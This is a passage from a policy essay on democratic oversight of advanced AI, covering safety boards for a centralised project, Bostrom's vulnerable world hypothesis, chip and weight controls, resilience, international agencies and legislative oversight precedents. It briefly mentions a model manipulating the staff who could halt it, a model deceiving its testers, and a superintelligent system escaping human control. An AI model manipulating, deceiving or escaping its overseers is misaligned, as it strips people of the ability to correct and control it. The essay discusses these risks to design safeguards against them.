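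### Designs that spread control

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how the government could centralise AI less dangerously, without taking a position on whether it should. She proposes that Congress create a civilian board of technical experts with legal power over the project. Before training a large model, staff would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. They would have to do so again after the main stage of training, before using the model internally, and before giving it access to anything new. Each time, the work could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

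Stopping would be much easier, since any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once through a single duty officer. The project would keep this officer away from the model so that the model could not manipulate him. A longer halt would need approval from increasingly senior people. Hastings-Woodhouse borrows the idea from Toyota, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line. As with other stop orders, a needless halt is easy to reverse.

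One of her models for the board is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, no more than three of them from the same party. If an AI board copied that rule and required four votes out of five, no party could approve a dangerous step alone. The rule would offer little protection if the president could dismiss members because of how they voted.

The greater weakness is that the board would judge only whether the technology was safe. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves decisions about its strategic use to others and says the concentration of power is beyond the scope of her report. Yet someone planning a coup would want a system that never malfunctions and always obeys its leader, and such a system could pass all her checkpoints. A central project would need separate limits on who may give the system orders and for what. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the legislature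 approve the appointment and removal of the project's top officials, and perhaps its most important decisions too.

Forethought proposes limiting what the project controls. The project might do only the initial training and safety testing, then pass models nearly as good as its best to private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. This would keep the most expensive and dangerous step in one place while sharing the benefits among many people. But the project would still have the strongest model, and Forethought itself asks what would make a very powerful project continue to obey such rules.

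When Kuiken described the commission's idea, he mentioned the Apollo programme as well as contracts. Apollo is a better precedent for a democracy than the Manhattan Project. NASA was a civilian agency, private contractors built most of the equipment, and Congress debated the budget in public, whereas officials hid the Manhattan Project's purpose from most of the legislators who funded it. Nobody could hide a superintelligence data centre anyway, so running the project openly would sacrifice little secrecy. However, an Apollo-style AI programme would need rules to stop its managers from using the AI against Americans, which NASA never needed because a Moon rocket gave it no power over them.

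Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's open global investment model, companies would continue to develop AI, with shareholders from around the world and rules set by their host government. Foreigners who owned part of the leading company would share in its profits, and their governments might have less reason to sabotage it. The model is a weak form of democratic control because people with more money could buy more votes. Anthropic's founders also show that a company can sell most of its shares to the public without giving up control, so the model depends on rules about voting as well as ownership.

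An AI project run jointly by several governments would represent more of the people whom AI affects than a project run by one. It would also be harder for one leader to capture. But the governments might take longer to agree, and most of their citizens would have only indirect influence on their decisions. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores how desirable such a project would be and what the best feasible version might look like.

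A government can also get some of the safety benefit without merging companies. Forethought suggests that separate companies could need approval from a central body before training a significantly more capable model. If that cut each company's risk to 2%, as in the table, a merger would be worthwhile only if it added less than a 5% chance of a seizure of power. The companies could still audit one another's systems, and the government would not depend on one supplier. But the central body could bind only developers within its government's reach.

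## Preventing dangerous AI everywhere

A US regulator can stop an American company from training a dangerous model, but it has no authority over a company in China. If a single unsafe system could cause a worldwide disaster, somebody would have to control everyone able to build or run one. This requirement would harm democracy more than any other in the incompatibility claim, because it could mean watching entire populations and imposing rules on people who never voted for them.

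### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than care.

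He illustrates the danger with an alternative history in which anyone could make an atomic bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, without plutonium or enriched uranium. If a government banned nuclear physics, every dismissed physicist would wonder why, and some would work it out. Nobody could remove glass and metal from the economy either. Sooner or later some people would destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what would happen.

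Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He argues that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim it is true.

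| Type of vulnerability | How the disaster happens | Bostrom's example | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Easy nuclear bombs | Preventive policing, with global governance if some states refuse to do it |
| Type 2a | Powerful actors gain by using destructive force or taking huge risks | A nuclear first strike that the attacker would survive | Global governance |
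| Type 2b | Many people each do slight damage, and it adds up | Much worse global warming | Global governance and, in some cases, closer policing |
| Type 0 | A technology has a hidden flaw that nobody intended | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, if others are cautious too |

AI could fit more than one of Bostrom's types. He suggests that a race to build superintelligence might be a real case of Type 2a, since the leading developer might have to launch an unsafe system or lose its lead to someone more reckless. A model that anyone could download and use to make a deadly virus would belong to Type 1. Governments have to restrain a handful of companies and states to end a race, but they might need to watch everyone to prevent misuse of a Type 1 technology.

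Bostrom considers gentler remedies and finds that none works in general. Stopping all technological progress would itself be a catastrophe. Secrecy fails when someone else makes the same discovery, and punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die. He estimates that even halving the number of people who want mass destruction would cut Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many such people a future disaster would require. If the number could be anything from one to a million, with each power of ten equally likely, halving the group would lower the chance of disaster by about five percentage points. This is because halving is a drop of about 0.3 of a power of ten, and the range covers six.

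### Surveillance and its dangers

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive policing might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both people and software watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world output.

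Such a system would have to be almost perfect. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which in a world of 8 billion means at least 8,000 people. If each of them tried to destroy a city and the police stopped 99%, 80 cities would still be destroyed. He also expects that after a few cities were destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners if there were 8,000 plotters.

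A majority might well vote for these measures. The policy could still be undemocratic by van Buuren's definition, because citizens who know that officials can hear every conversation are not free to organise against those officials.

Bostrom himself gives similar warnings. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. A world government would be a "single point of failure", and if a bad ideology captured it, nobody elsewhere could show that a better system was possible. He considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, because the warning before a disaster might be only hours or days. But he calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to activate it. One safeguard would be to require permission from several independent parties before the system could operate,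 with each party seeing no more than it needed. He argues for taking global policing seriously but does not recommend introducing it, and he offers no judgement on whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

Hanson (2018) replied in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, before the journal version appeared. He was sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and he warned against relying too much on governance. His doubt about the trend weakens the case for making large sacrifices now, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis, which concerns what happens at some level of technology, however distant. His warning about governance is harder to answer, since a permanent worldwide tyranny might be about as bad as the disasters it was meant to prevent. Harsh surveillance could also turn more people against civilisation, which would enlarge the group it exists to stop.

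Some people think the apparent absence of aliens might be evidence that advanced civilisations tend to destroy themselves. Nielsen (2023) opens his response to Bostrom by quoting the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought such despair "quite premature".

### Uranium, chips and weights

How much policing AI would need depends on how easily people can copy it. If a dangerous system takes a vast data centre to build and run, inspectors can visit the data centres and leave everyone else alone, but they would have to inspect people's laptops if the system could fit on one.

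Nuclear controls work largely because uranium and plutonium are scarce. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear experience. Many of them look for an AI input that governments could control in the same way, usually the advanced chips that developers need to train large models. The table compares these inputs.

| Input | Who can supply it? | Can people copy it? | Can inspectors find it? | Can a government take it back? |
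|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | A few states with large plants | No | Often, partly because it is radioactive | Yes |
| Advanced chips | Very few manufacturers | No, but rivals can learn to make their own | Large clusters are fairly easy to find, smuggled chips much harder | Yes, if it can find them |
| Model weights | Any developer with enough chips, then anyone with a copy | Yes, perfectly and at almost no cost | Rarely, since they are just files | Not once they are public |
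| Algorithms | Any capable researcher | Yes, as soon as someone understands them | No | No |

Chips are the closest match to uranium, and their supply chain is narrow. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. But chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect. Hatz also reports a more basic difference, which is that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the release of trained weights. The researchers who favour chip controls acknowledge this too.

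AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the analogy between AI and nuclear technology for three reasons. First, AI has far more uses. Second, AI has no input that a group of governments can keep from everyone else, as large-scale smuggling of advanced chips into China suggests. The article describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control such an input. Third, even one crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its quality.

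This is a strong argument that chip controls can't permanently keep anyone from getting AI. It is a weaker argument against using them to gain time, which the article accepts they can do. The article also allows that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage. If it did, even a year's delay could matter enormously. Hatz defends the analogy on other grounds, arguing that a policy that worked for uranium still teaches something though it would fail for software, and that the sweeping proposals of the 1940s make it easier to discuss bold ones now.

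Verification may be more feasible than the table suggests. In one of the studies Hatz reviews, Mauricio Baker concludes that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking nuclear arms control if governments focus on chips and develop the methods in advance. Inspectors would then watch a limited number of buildings. Democracies already inspect slaughterhouses and chemical plants, and they don't need to surveil the public to do it.

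In van Buuren's terms, mass surveillance to prevent dangerous AI is therefore a strategic limit as long as training requires large numbers of advanced chips. It would be much closer to an inherent limit if anyone could run a catastrophic model at home and there were no other barriers.

### How long restriction lasts

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, show how quickly abilities spread. The leading one in early December 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced it in October and promised the weights by November 4. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it scored 55 at launch on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. Willison writes that no open-weight model, released or promised, had come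 so close to the top before.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index designed for comparisons over time. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights were released. Because a released model's score stays fixed, the gap grows each day, and by December 3 it was 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

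Other measures give longer delays. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October the best open model trailed closed ones by six to seven months in hacking ability. Across all abilities, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The results probably differ because developers can train for questions they have seen, so the private tests may be the better guide. Mills says that Anthropic and OpenAI keep much stronger models to themselves, and all these figures leave those models out.

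On this evidence, withholding a model delays the spread of its abilities by two months to a year. Half a year is useful if defenders use it to repair software, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview, but it is very little time to negotiate a treaty. If the danger has no remedy, a delay only postpones the same harm by a few months.

One country's restrictions would also miss much of the problem. If Congress banned the publication of advanced weights, new Ergo models would disappear from the American market, but Kimi, the stronger of the two, would remain. The export controls that took Anthropic's models offline in June had no effect on Chinese developers. A joint rule binding the United States and China would cover far more, but it would have to take effect before weights are published, and Moonshot AI already offers Kimi's for public download.

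The size of the best open models still gives governments some leverage. Kimi has 2.8 trillion weights, so at one byte each it needs about 2.8 terabytes of memory. Most people could run it only on rented servers, and a law could require server companies to watch for dangerous use. But this barrier also weakens over time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

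### Resilience as an alternative

If dangerous abilities will spread anyway, a society can prepare to withstand them. After automated trading contributed to the 2010 stock market crash, for example, regulators introduced circuit breakers, which limit the damage without banning the software. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made such preparation their main approach to catastrophic risk in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI's abilities may grow indefinitely, but they argue that harm comes mainly from how people use AI, and that the safest point to intervene is before a system's abilities give it power to act on the world. They also expect adoption to be slow. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work.

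The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a follow-up from May 2026, calls non-proliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. Resilience spreads defences across society. Four independent defences that each stop half of all attacks would together stop about 94%, more than a single barrier that stops 90%, and if one failed, the other three would remain.

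Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They consider AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they think human institutions will set the pace of change, and they expect very capable models to remain widely available. They want other defences besides making models behave well, and they write that resilience, "the most neglected component today, must become central."

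Resilience is much easier to reconcile with democracy than a worldwide ban is. A city council can pay for a backup water supply and a legislature can require hospitals to update their software, and neither needs secrecy or a world government. Voters can see whether the work has been done. If Kapoor and his colleagues are right, the pressure for extraordinary powers comes partly from neglecting this work. The May essay predicts that governments that don't invest in resilience will be forced into measures that are more onerous and less effective.

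However, slow adoption is less reassuring than it seems. A hospital may take years to change its procedures, but a criminal needs only one attack that works. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Some operators of essential services have also adopted AI before safeguards were in place. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States faster than anyone can protect against the risks.

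The hardest cases for resilience are disasters that nobody could absorb. Bostrom imagines a virus that five moderately skilled people could make in a year and that would kill billions after a single release. Defences that stop 94% of attacks would work very well against fraud but would be inadequate here, since 20 attempts would have about a 70% chance of at least one success. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin a loop of self-improvement that ends with systems able to do things Narayanan and Kapoor consider impossible. Such a system might get past every defence for the same reason, so the defences would no longer be independent.

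These objections show that resilience can't replace every restriction, but they don't make Bostrom's panopticon the only alternative. Someone with a dangerous model and a plan for a virus still needs DNA. Bostrom himself suggests that a few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA as a service, so laboratories wouldn't need their own synthesis machines. That would restrict one narrow trade without affecting most people's lives. No comparable barrier exists against a superintelligent system that escapes human control, so the only reliable protection would be to prevent anyone from building one. For now, that means restraining the few organisations with enough chips to do so.

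### Who should have a say

A few organisations in two or three countries can make decisions that affect everyone. Political theorists have two main principles for who should have a say in such decisions. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say. The narrower all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone whom the decision binds, usually because a government can force them to obey. Dahl's criterion of inclusion is closer to the second, since it covers the adults who live permanently under a state's laws.

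Van Buuren applies both principles to nuclear weapons. A nuclear war would kill people in the target country, and fallout could kill people in neutral ones, yet none of them can vote for the government that launches the missiles. All of them are affected, but whether they are also subjected depends on what counts as ruling them. A country that makes a nuclear threat tries to control a foreign government by threatening its people's lives, though it doesn't tax those people or prosecute them in its courts.

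The all-affected principle would give nearly everyone a claim to a say in decisions about AI. The strongest developers are in the United States and China. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, and China's citizens can't vote their government out. So at least 95% of the people who might die in an AI disaster have no electoral control over the governments best placed to prevent it.

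Taken literally, though, the principle is too demanding. Almost any decision by a large country affects somebody abroad, and nobody knows who will be affected until they know what the decision is. A more workable version would give people influence in proportion to what they stand to lose. Foreigners would then have a strong claim to influence decisions about an AI system that might kill them, but only a weak claim to influence the price of an American chatbot.

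Under the all-subjected principle, people have a right to be consulted about a decision only if it binds them. An American company that builds a dangerous AI system gives no orders to a farmer in Kenya, so she has no right to be consulted about it. A worldwide ban would bind her, so she would have a right to be consulted about the ban. Foreigners would therefore be entitled to more say over the precaution than over the danger, which suggests that the principle is incomplete when the greatest threat comes from something other than a command.

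But a ban must also be justified to the people it binds. A country with few doctors might gain a great deal from advanced medical AI and could reasonably refuse a limit set by countries that already have good hospitals. Its citizens face the risks of AI but could also benefit from the medical care it provides, so a government that speaks only about the risks does not fully represent them.

### Who would control an international agency

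An international agency could give those people some representation, depending on its design. The most ambitious precedent is the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946. Countries would have handed dangerous nuclear work to an international body with a monopoly over it. Hatz reports that emerging Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty and excessive secrecy all eroded support for the plan. One study she reviews concludes that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. By the same account, the Non-Proliferation Treaty later succeeded because both superpowers had become vulnerable and gained from keeping nuclear weapons away from others.

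| Proposal | Who would control it | What it could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agency that does all the most dangerous AI work | Member governments, though the leading AI powers would probably write the rules | Its own sites, and large data centres elsewhere | A single body would hold enormous power |
| An inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Member governments | Chips, data centres and company records | It could expose a violation but might not be able to stop it |
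| A club that shares AI's benefits and denies chips to outsiders | The countries that make chips and AI | Chip sales and rules inside member countries | Outsiders would live with rules they had no part in making |
| A standards body like the one for civil aviation | Member governments, with advice from industry | Whether countries apply agreed standards | It couldn't restrain a country determined to race |
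| Enforcement by one superpower | That country's government | Whatever its spies can discover | Nobody else would have a say |

The last row is included because Bostrom observes that one dominant superpower could meet the safety requirement in theory. His argument requires the capacity to prevent a catastrophe, whether or not that capacity is legitimate, so a supporter of democracy has to add legitimacy as a separate condition.

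Hatz finds that the IAEA is the most discussed model and the most criticised. The agency has struggled to enforce its rules, software changes faster than treaties, and private companies dominate AI. Governments also disagree about the danger of AI, whereas Hiroshima left little doubt about the danger of nuclear weapons. Many of the works she reviews therefore recommend several overlapping bodies instead. AI Frontiers proposes building on existing ones such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. This approach suits aircraft software and medical devices, where governments have broadly the same goals, but it would do little about a race to superintelligence, where their goals differ.

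Like a joint AI project, an agency run by member governments would give most citizens only indirect influence. Choosing its voting rules would also be difficult. If each country had one vote, Tuvalu's 10,000 or so people would count for as much as India's 1.4 billion. Allocating votes by population would let authoritarian governments vote on behalf of people who never chose them.

A narrow mandate would make these defects easier to accept. Bostrom's argument supports only the power to prevent acts that a very large majority strongly condemns and to settle disputes where failure would devastate civilisation. An AI agency with that mandate could inspect training runs above a published size and would have no reason to read what people type to a chatbot. Member countries could approve its budget each year and publish its findings, and a separate court could hear complaints against it. Bostrom's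 idea of requiring consent from several independent parties would also work better here than in a system that watches everyone, because they would have far fewer decisions to approve.

An agreement could also begin without an agency. Another article in AI Frontiers argues that the United States and China could verify a slowdown without futuristic technology by giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. Two governments could arrange this much faster than the whole world could negotiate a treaty. Other countries would still be left out, so the agreement should give some of them places among the auditors and let the auditors publish any violation they find.

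## Legislatures, courts and independent inspectors

Auditors inside an AI company would see things they could not publish, and most citizens would have no way to tell whether they were doing the job well. Democracies have had this problem with nuclear weapons and spying for about eighty years. They usually let experts do the secret work, clear a few elected members or judges to watch them, and leave the public to judge the results later. Four questions help to show whether such an arrangement is delegation or guardianship under another name:

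- Who appoints the experts? Citizens have lent their authority only if they can trace the appointment back to someone they elected.
- Who can overrule or remove the experts? If nobody can, the public has no way to take its authority back.
- What may the overseers see? An overseer who sees only what the experts select is really just trusting the experts.
- When does the public learn what happened? Voters can punish a bad decision only while the people responsible still want their votes.

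### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1946, in the same act that made nuclear information classified from the moment it was created. The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, and at most five from each chamber could belong to the same party. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the nuclear programme, had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". This duty matters because a committee can't request information about a project it doesn't know exists. From 1954 the Defense Department had the same duty for its nuclear work.

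The arrangement's formal rules did well on the first three tests. An elected president appointed the commissioners with the Senate's consent, Congress could overrule them by law or through the budget, and the committee had access to far more information than other legislators.

The committee sometimes used that access well. In 1956 the commission approved construction of the Fermi reactor near Detroit, although its safety advisers had reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The commission had not published their report. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the committee, objected, and in 1957 Congress required the advisers' reports on reactors to be public. Construction continued, and part of the reactor's core melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

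In late 1960 several members of Congress toured NATO bases in Europe, where allied aircraft stood ready with American nuclear bombs. In some places the main protection against misuse was a single American guard with a rifle. The members reported this secretly to the incoming Kennedy administration, and in 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks for the weapons in Europe. Voters didn't know about the danger, so only someone with access could have raised it.

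But the committee also wanted nuclear technology to succeed. Its leaders pressed for the hydrogen bomb in 1949, and in the 1950s they wanted the government to build power reactors faster than the commission did. Several members came from states with nuclear laboratories or uranium mines. By the 1970s, critics of reactor safety saw the committee as a promoter of the industry it was supposed to oversee. Congress split the commission's regulatory and promotional work between two agencies in 1974. It abolished the committee in 1977 and divided its work among several other committees.

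"Capture" may be the wrong word for people who were already enthusiasts when they arrived. The committee's monopoly did more harm, because no rival committee had the access or the staff to contradict it. The present US arrangements for AI have a similar weakness, because the Commerce Department must both promote American technology abroad and restrict models that seem dangerous.

### The intelligence committees

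Until the 1970s, the few senior legislators who oversaw the CIA asked it very little. Then a Senate inquiry led by Frank Church found that intelligence agencies had opened Americans' mail, spied on civil rights leaders and plotted to kill foreign leaders. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976 and the House followed in 1977. A 1980 law required the agencies to keep the committees fully and currently informed, a duty first introduced in the atomic energy act.

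A president can ignore the duty to inform Congress. In January 1986 Ronald Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and told the CIA director not to tell Congress about them. The congressional intelligence committees found out in November, after a Lebanese magazine published the story.

Officials can also obey the law and still leave legislators unable to oversee them. For the most sensitive covert actions, they may inform only eight members of Congress, the leaders of both parties in each chamber and on each intelligence committee. The Bush administration briefed a similarly small group about its warrantless wiretapping after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to the vice president that he could not evaluate the programme, because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and was not allowed to consult his staff. The public learned of the programme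 from a newspaper in December 2005. If officials told a legislator, alone and in confidence, that an AI model had crossed a danger threshold, that legislator would be in much the same position as Rockefeller.

Senator Ron Wyden understood a secret program but could not tell the public about it. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked the director of national intelligence whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. The director said no. Wyden knew this was false, but the public didn't find out until Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents in June.

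The Senate committee's investigation of CIA interrogations went better. Its staff reviewed more than six million pages, and in December 2014 the committee published a summary of about 500 pages. It concluded that the agency had misled Congress and the White House about how brutal its methods were and how well they worked. CIA employees had searched computers that the Senate staff were using, for which the agency's director apologised. The committee was plainly independent of the agency, but the summary came 12 years after the programme began, and the full report remains classified.

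### The surveillance court and the inspectors general

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978, decides whether the government may wiretap suspected spies and terrorists. The chief justice picks its 11 judges from the ordinary federal courts for seven-year terms. The court usually hears only the government's side. Between 1979 and 2012 it rejected 11 of nearly 34,000 applications.

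That figure makes the court look more passive than it is. By its own count, it obtained substantive changes to about a quarter of the applications it received during three months of 2013. In 2009 it found that the NSA had repeatedly broken its rules for searching Americans' phone records, and it restricted the agency's access. But it had allowed the NSA to collect those records in bulk since 2006, and it wrote its first full legal justification for the collection only after Snowden's leak. In 2015 an ordinary appeals court heard both sides and held that the statute had never authorised the programme. A law passed the same year lets the surveillance court hear outside advocates and requires the government to consider publishing the court's important opinions.

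The court also depends on what applicants tell it. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, an official who audits the department from inside, found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to the Trump campaign. Judges had approved all four applications. The inspector general found the errors because he could read the FBI's files and question its staff.

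Inspectors general do well on access and fairly well on publication, but they are easy to remove. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them at once, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

### Whether access captures or silences overseers

Sceptics say that overseers with access to secrets will come to share the experts' outlook, and that any who don't will be unable to tell anyone what they know. There is good evidence for both dangers. The atomic energy committee promoted the work it oversaw, and Wyden had to keep quiet about an answer he knew was false.

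However, neither result is inevitable. People with full access made the visit to the NATO bases, issued the 2009 court order and wrote the interrogation report, and no outsider could have done the same work. Overseers have tended to do better when they had their own staff and could examine records or sites themselves. They have done worst when officials briefed a few of them in a closed room. Counting cases can't show how often oversight works, because many failures are known only through leaks and some successes are probably still secret.

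Overseers also need a lawful way to publish. Since 1976 the Senate's rules have let its intelligence committee vote to disclose classified information. If the president objects, the full Senate decides, but it has never used this procedure to overrule a president. A legislature that wanted AI overseers to be able to publish could let a court decide on disclosure, because a court would have less to fear from the executive.

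### Public rules with secret parts

Many of these failures suggest ways to write a better law. As Thompson argued, the rule should be public. A classified annex can hold the facts that would help an adversary, and a full committee with cleared staff should be able to read it. The annex must not give anyone new powers. In the phone records programme, officials kept their interpretation of a public statute secret, so Americans could not read the rule they were living under.

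Emergency powers should expire unless somebody makes a case for keeping them, and the official who used them should not be the one who decides. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, presidents renew their own emergencies each year, and one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 has lasted ever since. But when the law behind the phone records programme came up for renewal in 2015, Congress let it lapse and then passed a narrower one.

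The law should also require a review afterwards and name the reviewer and the date, so that the review doesn't depend on anyone suspecting a mistake. After that date, the burden should be on officials to justify keeping the record secret.

### AI laws and outside evaluators

The main arrangements for checking frontier developers differ a good deal on the four tests.

| Arrangement | Who does the checking | Power over the developer | What they may see | What the public gets |
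|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The state's emergency services office and attorney general | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use | The developer's safety framework and a report on each new model, with yearly incident totals from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | A new office in the state's financial regulator | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Incident reports within 72 hours | The developer's safety framework and yearly reports from the office |
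| EU AI Act, with fines for general-purpose models since August 2026 | The European Commission's AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and orders to withdraw a model | Technical documents and, if necessary, the model itself | A summary of the training data, but little about safety |
| METR | A nonprofit's staff | None | What each company agrees to show | METR's reports, after any redactions |
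| UK AI Security Institute | Civil servants | None | What each company agrees to show | What the institute decides to publish |

SB 53 gives the public information early, but no official has to approve a developer's framework, so a company can comply with that part of the law by writing weak rules for itself and following them. Under the EU's rules, developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The AI Office can demand evidence and order changes, but most of what it learns stays confidential. A law that combined California's publication requirements with the AI Office's powers would do better on the tests than either existing law.

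Outside evaluators cannot compel anyone to cooperate, so a company that dislikes a report could refuse to invite them back, and this could pressure them to soften their findings. METR has still published findings that were awkward for Anthropic, though Anthropic's redactions limited what readers could check. The UK institute answers to ministers, and through them to Parliament, so it has a clearer democratic mandate than METR, but it also depends on companies' cooperation.

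Whistleblowers are the last resort when every formal overseer is misinformed. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities, but mainly those whose job is to manage such risks. An engineer on another team who notices a model deceiving its testers may have less protection. The European Union's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August.

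### Federal attempts to override the states

The US government may displace the state laws before anyone knows how well they work. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), an executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules would override a law like Colorado's AI Act where they conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor an agency can override state laws in this way.

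By late November Congress had not passed a statute overriding the states. But in May Colorado had replaced its act with a milder one, before any court ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The threat of being overruled seems to have been enough to make the state weaken its law. Fear of another export-control letter may likewise be enough to change what developers do.

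Some members of Congress have wanted a statute overriding state AI laws for more than a year. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported one Republican attempt in November 2025. In March, Senator Marsha Blackburn drafted a bill to turn the December order into law, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. A later Senate draft would override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and create a federal power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

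The best-known proposal is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. It proposes overriding state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that Trahan had already faced significant opposition over the override. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), thinks the draft could displace all three state laws on frontier developers. The third, an Illinois bill, passed shortly before the draft appeared, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but thinks the override makes it harmful on balance.

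The same AI model is sold in Texas and California, so California's rules can affect Texans, who have no vote in California's elections. That is a democratic reason for Congress to debate and pass federal rules that replace the state ones. It doesn't justify removing the state rules without replacing them, which is all an executive order could do.

In November Trahan proposed a compromise in which federal rules would set a minimum and more protective state laws would stay in force. As Broadband Breakfast points out, someone would have to decide which laws are "more protective". A state law that required faster incident reports but fewer audits would be hard to classify.

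### Bills that would open the federal process

The Great American AI Act would also create a system of licensed private inspectors. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and hire one of these inspectors to check them, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Employees who suffered retaliation for reporting a breach of federal AI law could get their jobs back with double back pay.

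In July the same sponsors turned the frontier part into a narrower bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the new bill drops the whistleblower protections. The bill creates a confidential channel for any member of the public to report an incident, but an employee could still be fired for using it.

Inspectors under the FRONTIER Act would see unredacted records and cover internal use as well as releases. They would report at least every six months, and the developer would have to publish a redacted version of each report within 30 days and justify each redaction. If a federal or state attorney general thought a redaction was too broad, a Commerce Department official could read the original and decide whether it was. No official had this role when Anthropic redacted METR's work.

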